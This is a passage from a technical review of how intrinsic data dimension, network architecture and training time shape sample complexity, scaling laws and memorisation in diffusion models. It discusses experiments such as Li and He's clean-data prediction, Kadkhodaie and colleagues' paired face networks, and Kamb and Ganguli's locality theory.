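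The widening of the gap is better evidence than the gap itself, because the bias from using 256 pictures doesn't depend on the size of the training set. The widening suggests that the model improves faster on the pictures with 10 free inputs. This could be due to the extra updates rather than the extra pictures, and training every model for the same number of updates would show which. The theory also predicts a rate of n^(−1/d), at which ten times as many pictures reduce the error by 21% for d = 10 and by 2% for d = 100. Chakraborty and colleagues don't compare their curves with these figures.

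The paper concludes that sample complexity depends on the intrinsic dimension rather than the number of pixels. The experiment can support only the claim about intrinsic dimension, because the ambient dimension D was 2,352 throughout.

### Raising the ambient dimension alone

In *Back to Basics*, Li and He (2025) varied D in a generative experiment, and their result is less reassuring than the one Pope and colleagues got with classifiers. They placed two-dimensional data in spaces of 2, 8, 16 and 512 dimensions by multiplying each point by a random matrix with perpendicular columns of length 1, which kept the shape of the data exactly the same. In each space they trained diffusion models with five layers and 256 units per hidden layer.

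The models differed in what the network predicts. The noisy image z is the straight-line mixture used in flow matching,

z = t·x + (1 − t)·ε,

where x is the clean image and ε the noise. A network can predict x, ε or the velocity v = x − ε. Since z is known, any one of them determines the other two. For example,

ε = (z − t·x)/(1 − t).

Li and He trained all three kinds of network with the same loss, the squared error of the velocity. At D = 16, the networks that predicted noise or velocity already performed poorly, and at D = 512 they failed completely. Only the networks that predicted the clean data still gave reasonable results.

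Part of the reason is that a last hidden layer of 256 units can only produce outputs on a 256-dimensional flat set. Noise in 512 coordinates has equal variance in every direction, so the network can't reproduce at least half of its variance. The clean data span only two directions, and a network that predicts them doesn't have to output the noise, because the formula above recovers it from z. This limit doesn't explain the difficulties at D = 16, where 256 units are more than enough, so the noise must also be harder to learn in practice.

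The ambient dimension can affect how large a network needs to be, even if it doesn't affect how many examples are needed. A classifier doesn't have this problem because it outputs only a label.

Li and He report the same pattern on ImageNet. They trained transformers that divide an image into large patches and handle each patch as one unit. The patches were 16 by 16 pixels (768 values) for 256 by 256 images and 32 by 32 pixels (3,072 values) for 512 by 512 images. Networks that predicted clean images gave competitive results, while those that predicted noise or velocity could fail catastrophically. The network's width could be smaller than the number of values in a patch, and narrowing the network at one layer could even improve results.

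However, Li and He neither set nor measured d on ImageNet. Their result requires only that clean patches vary strongly in far fewer directions than noise does. This would be true even if the images did not lie near a curved manifold, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values.

Converting predicted noise into a clean image also amplifies errors in the prediction. The conversion is x = (z − (1 − t)·ε)/t, so at t = 0.01 an error in ε becomes 99 times as large in x. An error in the velocity does not grow, because x = z + (1 − t)·v. *Improving Diffusion Model Efficiency Through Patching* (2022) gives this amplification as a reason to avoid predicting noise. In its tests with patches 4 pixels wide, predicting clean images worked better than predicting noise, but predicting velocity worked about as well as predicting clean images, even though the velocity contains all of the noise.

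The two results are compatible if patch size matters. A colour patch 4 pixels wide has only 48 values, which a network can easily pass on, so amplification may be the main difference there. With hundreds or thousands of values per patch, velocity prediction fails too, and amplification can't explain that. The type of network also matters. Li and He note that the original DDPM, which used a U-Net, worked substantially better when it predicted noise, and that such convolutional networks don't fail catastrophically at high resolution.

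### Measuring the rate on known image manifolds

The experiments with GAN images compare levels of error, which depend on many things besides d. The slope of the error curve is a better test, because changing the volume of the manifold or the units of measurement shifts the curve without changing its exponent. Koulakis and Seibold (2026), in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, measured slopes on images whose geometry they could compute.

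The first dataset is a version of dSprites, which consists of 64 by 64 pixel drawings of a square, an ellipse or a heart. Each shape varies in scale, orientation, and horizontal and vertical position, so d is at most 4, while D is 4,096. The second extends COIL-20, a collection of photographs of 20 objects on a turntable, by also rescaling and rotating the images, which gives d = 3. Both datasets cover every combination of the settings on a dense grid, so the differences between neighbouring images give the manifold's volume, curvature and reach.

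Koulakis and Seibold fitted manifolds to between 1% and 100% of the available training images. They used two methods, one that fits a flat d-dimensional patch to the neighbours of each point and a β-VAE, which is a VAE with a heavier penalty on its codes, here ten numbers long. They measured the error as the largest distance from any of 500 test images to the fitted manifold. For dSprites, they varied d from 1 to 4 and compared the slopes with two theoretical rates, n^(−2/(2+d)) from Genovese and colleagues and n^(−1/d) from a 2018 upper bound by Fefferman and colleagues. The last column of the table adds the rate from Aamari and Levrard's theorem for fitting flat patches to a smooth manifold without noise.

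| d | Genovese and colleagues, 2/(2+d) | Fefferman and colleagues, 1/d | Flat patches without noise, 2/d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The measured slopes were closer to 1/d than to 2/(2+d). For the β-VAE on four-dimensional dSprites, the slope was close to 1/d or smaller, so halving the error would take at least about 16 times as many images. Koulakis and Seibold chose the constants in the bounds after measuring the curves, so that the bounds would enclose them. The results are therefore evidence only about the exponent.

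They consider a slope of 1/d natural for a method that fits flat patches. But the error of a flat patch on a smooth surface is roughly proportional to the square of the patch's width, so the last column uses 2/d. If that is the right comparison, the error fell only about half as fast as the theory for smooth manifolds predicts. The hard edges of the shapes may be one reason. When a square moves by several pixels, the pixels along its edge switch completely from dark to light, and a flat patch through the two positions contains overlays of the two images instead of images of the square in between. The 2/(2+d) rate isn't the natural comparison either, because it applies to noisy data and these images had no added noise.

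This design gives stronger evidence than the GAN experiments of a link between d and the speed of learning, but only for d up to 4. Koulakis and Seibold say their framework is limited to four or five dimensions because a dense grid quickly becomes too large as d grows. The error they measured also depends only on where the manifold is, so a model that located it perfectly but generated almost nothing except hearts would have an error of zero.

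They also tracked the geometry of the images through the layers of a β-VAE. The curvature rose and the reach fell in deeper layers, so the manifolds came closer to intersecting themselves, while the classes moved further apart in layers closer to the code. If other autoencoders behave similarly, the codes used by latent diffusion models may have a smaller reach than the images, and the guarantees for diffusion models weaken as the reach shrinks.

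### Scaling laws

Scaling laws offer an indirect test of the role of d on real data. A scaling law is an empirical formula for how a network's loss falls as the network, its training set or its computing budget grows. When there is so much data that overfitting isn't a problem, the loss falls roughly as N^(−a), where N is the number of parameters. Sharma and Kaplan (2020) propose in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* that a is about 4/d.

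Suppose a network approximates a smooth function on a d-dimensional cube of width 1 by dividing the cube into N cells and using a linear function in each. The cells have width s = N^(−1/d). The error in each cell is about s², so the squared error is about s⁴, or N^(−4/d). ReLU networks are also piecewise linear, and Sharma and Kaplan conjecture that their loss falls in the same way as the number of parameters grows. If so, halving the loss for d = 26 would take about 90 times as many parameters.

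Sharma and Kaplan estimate this d by applying TwoNN to the activations of the network's last hidden layer, rather than to the data in pixel space. They reason that a network keeps only the variation that matters for its task.

They first tested the formula where they could control the number of input variables. A randomly initialised "teacher" network computed a function of 2 to 19 inputs, and "student" networks of many sizes learned to imitate it from an unlimited supply of examples. Across these teachers, 4/a was close to the measured d. The table also includes two real tasks and two additional teachers chosen to depend properly on all their inputs.

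| Task | Measured d | 4/a |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher with 3 inputs | 2.98 | 3.3 |
| Teacher with 6 inputs | 5.31 | 4.9 |
| CIFAR-10 classification (figures from earlier studies) | about 8 | about 8 |
| GPT-type language models | over 90 | 53 |

Sharma and Kaplan then summed the outputs of several teachers with separate inputs. The measured d was about the sum of the separate dimensions, but the exponent depended only on the largest. With a 3-input and a 6-input teacher together, for example, the loss fell about as fast as for the 6-input teacher alone. This agrees with Boffi and colleagues' theorem that for independent groups of variables, the largest group determines the rate. The total d can therefore greatly overstate how hard a task is.

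Sharma and Kaplan's own convolutional networks also matched the formula quite well on CIFAR-10, although they overfitted even at the smallest sizes, which makes the exponent harder to measure. The trends on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN were less clear. The d in these tests is much smaller than the pixel-based estimates. The formula would give an exponent of 0.15 for CIFAR-10 if d were 26, as Pope and colleagues estimated, instead of the 0.5 found in the earlier study. The match therefore supports a link between the exponent and the dimension of what the network has learned, but it provides little evidence about the dimension of the photographs.

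The equality a = 4/d does not hold for language models. Published measurements give an exponent of about 0.076, which corresponds to d = 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured a dimension of more than 90 in the small version of GPT-2. An exponent of 4/90 would mean that halving the loss takes about 6 million times as many parameters, compared with about 9,000 times at the observed exponent. They point out that their theory only requires a to be at least 4/d, because a function with a simple structure can be easier to learn than its dimension suggests. This inequality is hard to refute, since almost any large estimate of d satisfies it.

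The measured d for text also depends on the choice of points. Sharma and Kaplan got their estimate of more than 90 by taking one activation vector from each of 10,000 passages. When they used the 1,024 tokens of a single passage, the estimate was about 7. They found their estimates fairly accurate up to about 20 dimensions and less reliable above that. Schulte and Rügamer later found that TwoNN estimates in hidden layers closely follow how evenly the variance is spread, which raises further doubt about whether such figures measure a dimension at all.

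Even a perfect match would concern the number of parameters, not the number of examples. Sharma and Kaplan note that the exponents for dataset size are often similar, usually slightly larger, and could be explained by interpolation between points on the manifold. But they leave dataset size out of their theory because learning from limited data also depends on how training avoids overfitting.

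## Memorisation and generalisation in trained diffusion models

As noted earlier, a diffusion model that reached the lowest possible training loss would only reproduce its training images. With training images X₁ to Xₙ, the score that minimises the loss at noise level σ is

s(x) = Σ w_j (X_j − x)/σ²,

where the weights w_j are proportional to exp(−‖X_j − x‖²/2σ²) and add up to 1. Each training image pulls the noisy image x towards itself. Suppose the two nearest are at distances 1.0 and 1.1. At σ = 0.3 the nearer one has about three times the weight of the other, and at σ = 0.05 about 10¹⁸ times. As the noise falls, x therefore ends up on a single training image. The generated distribution consists of n separate points, so its dimension is 0.

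Trained models produce new images, and a low intrinsic dimension d cannot explain this by itself. The exact minimiser copies training images unless many of them lie within a distance σ of one another, where σ is the noise level at which sampling stops. Even in a 26-dimensional cube of width 1, a spacing of 0.1 would require 10²⁶ images. Trained networks must therefore differ from the exact minimiser in a way that produces sensible images between the training examples.

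### Networks trained on separate sets of faces

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, trained pairs of U-Nets on CelebA faces reduced to 80 by 80 pixels. The two networks in each pair shared no training images, and the training sets ranged in size from 1 to 100,000 faces. Both networks generated images from the same random noise.

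When trained on up to 100 faces each, the networks generated near copies of their own training images. With 1,000 faces each, their outputs resembled distorted training images. With 100,000 faces each, the two networks generated nearly identical faces, which did not resemble the images in either training set. A different convolutional network gave the same result with two sets of 20,000 bedroom photographs at 32 by 32 pixels.

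This agreement is a stronger check than equal errors on training and test images, which the networks also reached at 100,000 faces. It shows that the output hardly depends on which faces the network was trained on, but the learned distribution could still be wrong, because two networks with the same architecture could make the same mistake. From some starting points, the two networks also produced different faces, with their paths separating about halfway through generation.

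Limited capacity may have prevented copying in this experiment, since each network had 7.6 million weights, while 100,000 faces at this resolution contain at least 640 million pixel values. Larger pictures required more training images to close the gap between training and test error, but the number did not rise in proportion to the number of pixels. The increase was much smaller from 80 to 160 pixels wide than from 40 to 80. However, Kadkhodaie and colleagues also used larger networks for larger pictures, so this is only weak evidence that the ambient dimension D matters little.

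### The directions a denoiser keeps

To study how these networks generalise, Kadkhodaie and colleagues examined the denoiser's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how each output pixel responds to a small change in each input pixel. Its eigenvectors are patterns of pixel changes, and each eigenvalue is the fraction of its pattern that remains after denoising. For the best possible denoiser, the eigenvalues sum to the soft count of dimensions described earlier, and the average squared error is σ² times the average of this count.

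A U-Net was trained on 100,000 artificial pictures of a disk. The disk's horizontal position, vertical position, size and brightness varied, as did the brightness of the background, so the intrinsic dimension was d = 5. At low noise, the best denoiser keeps the five tangent directions and removes everything else, with an error of 5σ². The trained network kept five patterns that closely matched these directions, but it also partly kept wavy patterns along the disk's edge and across the background. The number of these extra patterns grew as the noise fell, so the error shrank more slowly than σ². Counting the directions this denoiser keeps would give a dimension above 5.

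On another class of artificial pictures, the wavy patterns are close to the best choice. These pictures consist of smooth regions separated by smooth contours, and α measures how smooth they are. In a suitable set of wavy patterns, the squared strength of the k-th strongest falls as k^(−(α+1)). The number of patterns stronger than the noise is then about σ^(−2/(α+1)), and the squared error is about

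σ² · σ^(−2/(α+1)) = σ^(2α/(α+1)).

For α = 4, reducing the noise tenfold raises the number of patterns worth keeping by a factor of 2.5, so these pictures have no fixed dimension. Trained U-Nets still reduced the error on them at close to the best rate theoretically possible, but did worse than possible on a five-dimensional manifold. Kadkhodaie and colleagues conclude that the networks are biased towards the wavy patterns, whether or not those patterns suit the data. This bias works well for photographs because they contain many smooth regions and contours.

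### Losing one group of directions at a time

A model can go through a stage between generating new images and copying training images. Achilli, Ventura and colleagues (2024) call this stage geometric memorisation in *Losing dimensions*. The model still varies its images in some directions, but in others it only reproduces values from the training set.

A version of the normal-bundle method estimates the dimension from the singular values of the score's Jacobian, where large values usually mark normal directions. When a model memorises, the score also pulls towards individual training images along the manifold, so singular values for tangent directions become large too and the estimated dimension falls.

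The clearest case is a flat test distribution with D = 30 and d = 7, where two of the seven directions have variance 1 and the other five have variance 0.3. With enough data, the singular values drop before the last two at high noise and before the last seven at low noise, because wider directions stand out from the noise first. A network trained on 500 points went through the same two stages, but at still lower noise the drop moved to before the last five, as the two widest directions became indistinguishable from normal directions.

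The model therefore stops generalising first along the directions with the highest variance. One explanation is that a limited number of examples leaves larger gaps along a wide direction than along a narrow one, so the noise stops bridging those gaps sooner. If turning the teapot changes the photograph more than dimming the lamp does, a model trained on too few photographs would first become limited to the teapot angles in its training set, while still producing new brightnesses.

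Achilli and colleagues also found a gradual loss of dimension on real images, using models trained on subsets of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, celebrity faces and photographs of churches. The estimated dimension was stable for training sets of around 10,000 images or more, declined smoothly between 10,000 and 1,000, and approached zero for smaller sets. At the intermediate sizes, the generated CIFAR-10 and church images looked foggy and pale, but the faces did not.

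The experiment on real images shows the decline in dimension but doesn't identify which visual features disappear first. The estimates also describe the score near the origin, which is on the manifold in the flat test distribution but may not be near the manifold of real photographs.

### Two kinds of memorised image

Ross, Kamkari and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models*, compare the local intrinsic dimension of the model's distribution at an image with that of the true distribution. If the model's is lower, they call the result overfitting-driven memorisation. For example, if teapot images vary in angle and brightness, but a model generates new brightnesses only at angles from the training set, its images have dimension 1 instead of 2. If both dimensions are equally low, they call it data-driven memorisation. For example, the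 prompt "The Great Wave off Kanagawa" leaves little room for variation, so even a perfect model would return something very close to Hokusai's print.

More data or a better model can reduce overfitting, but reducing data-driven memorisation requires changing the data. Ross and colleagues classify exact duplicates as data-driven memorisation because an image that recurs with positive probability has a true dimension of 0. *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* (2026) excludes duplicates from that category and treats them as a sampling bias. The disagreement is about whether the true distribution describes the web pages a company collected or the pictures that could exist.

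Ross and colleagues tested the framework on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images generated by a diffusion model and 50,000 by a GAN. They searched for the training images closest to the generated ones and labelled suspected cases of memorisation by hand. Memorised images generally had a lower estimated dimension under the model. For exact copies, the matching training images also had low estimates, so they classify this memorisation as data-driven. When the diffusion model copied a layout but changed the details, the matching training images had ordinary estimates and only the model's were low, which indicates overfitting.

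This classification depends on rankings. For the diffusion model, the model's dimension was estimated with the normal-bundle method and the data's with local PCA. Different estimators can differ several-fold on the same images. Unless the data have dimension 0 at a copied image, an exact copy involves some overfitting under the classification's definition. Simple images also get low estimates whether or not the model has memorised them.

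For Stable Diffusion, Ross and colleagues compared 86 known memorised images with about 4,250 others. FLIPD's dimension estimates were relatively low for the memorised images, even without their captions. But no estimator of the data's own dimension worked at this scale, so they could not separate the two kinds of memorisation. Trying to increase the dimension during generation sometimes produced chaotic textures, which also have high FLIPD estimates.

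### Training time

A network with enough capacity to memorise may not have trained long enough to do so. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained U-Nets on sets of 128 to 32,768 greyscale CelebA faces, each 32 by 32 pixels. They counted an output as a copy if it was less than a third as far from its nearest training image as from its second nearest.

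For a network with 4 million weights, image quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of how many faces it was trained on. The network began copying training images after about 300 steps per image, or about 307,000 steps with 1,024 faces and 4.9 million with 16,384. A larger dataset therefore leaves a longer period in which the model generates good new images. With about 330 faces there is no such period, because copying begins when quality levels off. Making the network wider shortened the time to peak quality and the time to copying by the same factor.

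When Bonnaire and colleagues used every training image in every step, the time before copying still grew in proportion to n. The delay therefore isn't caused by the network seeing each image less often when the dataset is larger. They attribute it to the exact minimiser having a smooth part, close to the true score, and a part that changes abruptly between neighbouring training images. Neural networks tend to learn the smooth part first.

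A mathematical analysis of a random-feature network reproduces the two times. The network's speed of learning depends on the eigenvalues of a matrix computed from the data, and these fall into two groups. The large eigenvalues correspond to what the network learns first, which lowers both training and test loss. The small ones correspond to what it learns later, over a time proportional to n, which lowers only the training loss. The data in this model are Gaussian with equal variance in all D directions, so the delay does not require low-dimensional data. A theory based on low dimension also does not predict when copying should begin.

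Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, confirmed the proportional delay on CIFAR-10 with sets of 2,048 to 16,384 images, and cite Favero and colleagues, who found it independently in 2025. Larger networks began copying training images sooner but produced better images before that point, so the ratio of network size to dataset size cannot be the whole explanation.

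Standard scores can easily miss copying. In their measurements, the FID of the generated images was nearly the same against training images as against test images, even as the model changed from producing new images to copies. This is because the training and test sets come from the same distribution and are close to each other. The earlier experiments that compared FID at different intrinsic dimensions therefore can't show whether their models generated anything new.

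Marion and Wu think the question of why large models don't copy their training data is largely resolved, because copying would take longer than any reasonable training budget allows. They consider what a model learns before that point the more important question. Avoiding copies is easy, since even a model that outputs pure noise does so. Low dimension may be more relevant to what a model learns before it starts copying. As noted earlier, the manifold is easier to learn through the score than the density on it, which would explain why a model can find the manifold before it begins to memorise.

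### Smoothing the score

A network that learns only the smooth part of the exact minimiser behaves roughly as if the score were blurred. Farghly, Potaptchik and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models and the Manifold Hypothesis*, show why such blurring can create new images without leaving the manifold.

Suppose the training images lie on a flat manifold M. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from x to a training image X_j is

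‖x − X_j‖² = ‖π(x) − X_j‖² + dist(x, M)²,

where π(x) is the point of M nearest to x. The second term is the same for every training image. The log density of the noisy training set is therefore a function of the position along M, plus −dist(x, M)²/2σ². Blurring the score amounts to averaging this log density over small random shifts of x. If the shifts have mean zero, averaging the distance term only adds a constant, which has no effect on the distribution. All the smoothing happens along the manifold.

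If the noise has standard deviation 0.01 and the blur 0.1, blurring the density itself spreads the samples to about 0.1 from the manifold in each normal direction. Blurring the score leaves this spread at 0.01 while still filling the gaps along the manifold.

On a curved manifold the separation is only approximate. The theorem of Farghly and colleagues requires the blur to change a point's distance from the manifold by less than 1/96 of the reach. In CIFAR-10's pixel space with d = 26, this means that a blur of equal size in every pixel must have a standard deviation below about 1/5,300 of the reach. This bound is sufficient for the proof but may be much stricter than necessary.

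Another experiment tested a wider range of blurs on 100 handwritten 4s, each encoded by a VAE as 32 numbers. The method returned the training images when the score was blurred slightly, and produced new images that still looked like 4s when it was blurred more. Blurring the density enough to get equally new images quickly ruined them.

The data alone do not determine which manifold the model fills in. For points on a wavy circle, a small blur of the score gave samples along the waves, a larger one gave a plain circle, and a still larger one gave a single point at the centre. Blurring in selected directions changed the dimension of the result. Farghly and colleagues argue that with limited data there may be no single correct manifold to recover, and that the architecture and training method determine which of several plausible ones the model learns. Because they applied the blur by hand to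 the exact minimiser, these experiments don't show that trained networks blur their scores in this way.

### Locality and translation symmetry

Convolutional networks compute each output pixel from a limited surrounding area and apply the same weights everywhere. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) derives the best score subject to these two restrictions. The formula is like that of the exact minimiser, except that each pixel moves towards the central pixels of the patches, from anywhere in the training images, that best match the small patch around it.

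Translation symmetry alone would yield only shifted copies of training images. Locality makes new images possible because distant parts of a picture can follow different training images, which produces a mosaic of training patches that fit together locally. For example, suppose the training set has one black and one white image, and patches are 3 by 3 pixels. The method can generate any black-and-white picture in which every pixel has the majority colour of its patch. There are exponentially many such pictures, although the training set has only two images and dimension 0. If the true distribution also contains only those two images, every new picture is an error.

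The theory predicts individual outputs, which no theory based on low dimension does. Kamb and Ganguli gave their formula and a trained network the same starting noise. The formula explained most of the variance in the network's output, with a median r² between 0.89 and 0.96 for two kinds of convolutional network on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA. They had to fit the patch size at each noise level to the trained networks. The formula also reproduced mistakes such as trousers with three legs. Late in generation the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so each part of the picture forms without information about how many legs there are elsewhere.

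Attention layers, which let distant parts of an image influence one another, weaken the match. On CIFAR-10, the formula matched a network with attention with a median r² of 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the exact minimiser. The network often produced a recognisable object where the formula gave an incoherent mosaic, so locality describes only part of what the network does. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the theory to discrete, language-like data and finds that locality and translation symmetry are not enough to explain masked diffusion, which generates by filling in hidden tokens.

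An experiment by Kadkhodaie and colleagues separates the effect of locality from that of low dimension. They applied the same random rearrangement of pixels to 100,000 face images. This preserves all distances between images, so d, the reach and the density along the manifold stay the same. The best possible denoiser is equally accurate on both versions, since it could undo the rearrangement first. Yet the trained convolutional network did much worse on the rearranged faces. A low d was therefore not enough for the network to denoise well, and its advantage on ordinary faces depended on neighbouring pixels being related.

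The two explanations may still work together. An 80 by 80 image contains 5,776 overlapping patches of 5 by 5 pixels, so 100,000 faces provide about 578 million patches. If the patches vary in far fewer ways than whole faces, two separate training sets can cover them densely enough to give nearly the same local score. In that case the relevant intrinsic dimension would be that of a patch.

### Compositional structure

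Images also contain larger parts that recur in different combinations. If the parts vary independently, a model that learns each one separately can need far fewer examples than we would expect from the total d. Boffi and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind for independent groups of variables.

If this explanation is right, a model will combine familiar parts in ways it has never seen, and it will need enough examples of each part but not of each combination. Low dimension alone implies neither, because a low-dimensional manifold need not divide into parts. Kamb and Ganguli cite 2024 studies by Sclocchi, Okawa and their colleagues in which diffusion models combined features of their training data in many new ways. Unlike locality, compositional structure can link parts that are far apart, such as the two sleeves of a shirt. The coherent objects generated by networks with attention are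 consistent with this, but that experiment did not vary the compositional structure of the data.

The explanations are hard to compare because architecture, training time and data all affect the result. Marion and Wu varied network size, dataset size, batch size and learning rate, but used only U-Nets because they considered a controlled comparison of architectures too delicate. Mirafzali and Marinescu describe the geometric, architectural and training-time explanations as complementary. They also report that diffusion models with different architectures and training procedures produce nearly the same outputs from the same starting noise when the sampler is deterministic. This would be hard to explain by the built-in restrictions of one kind of network alone.
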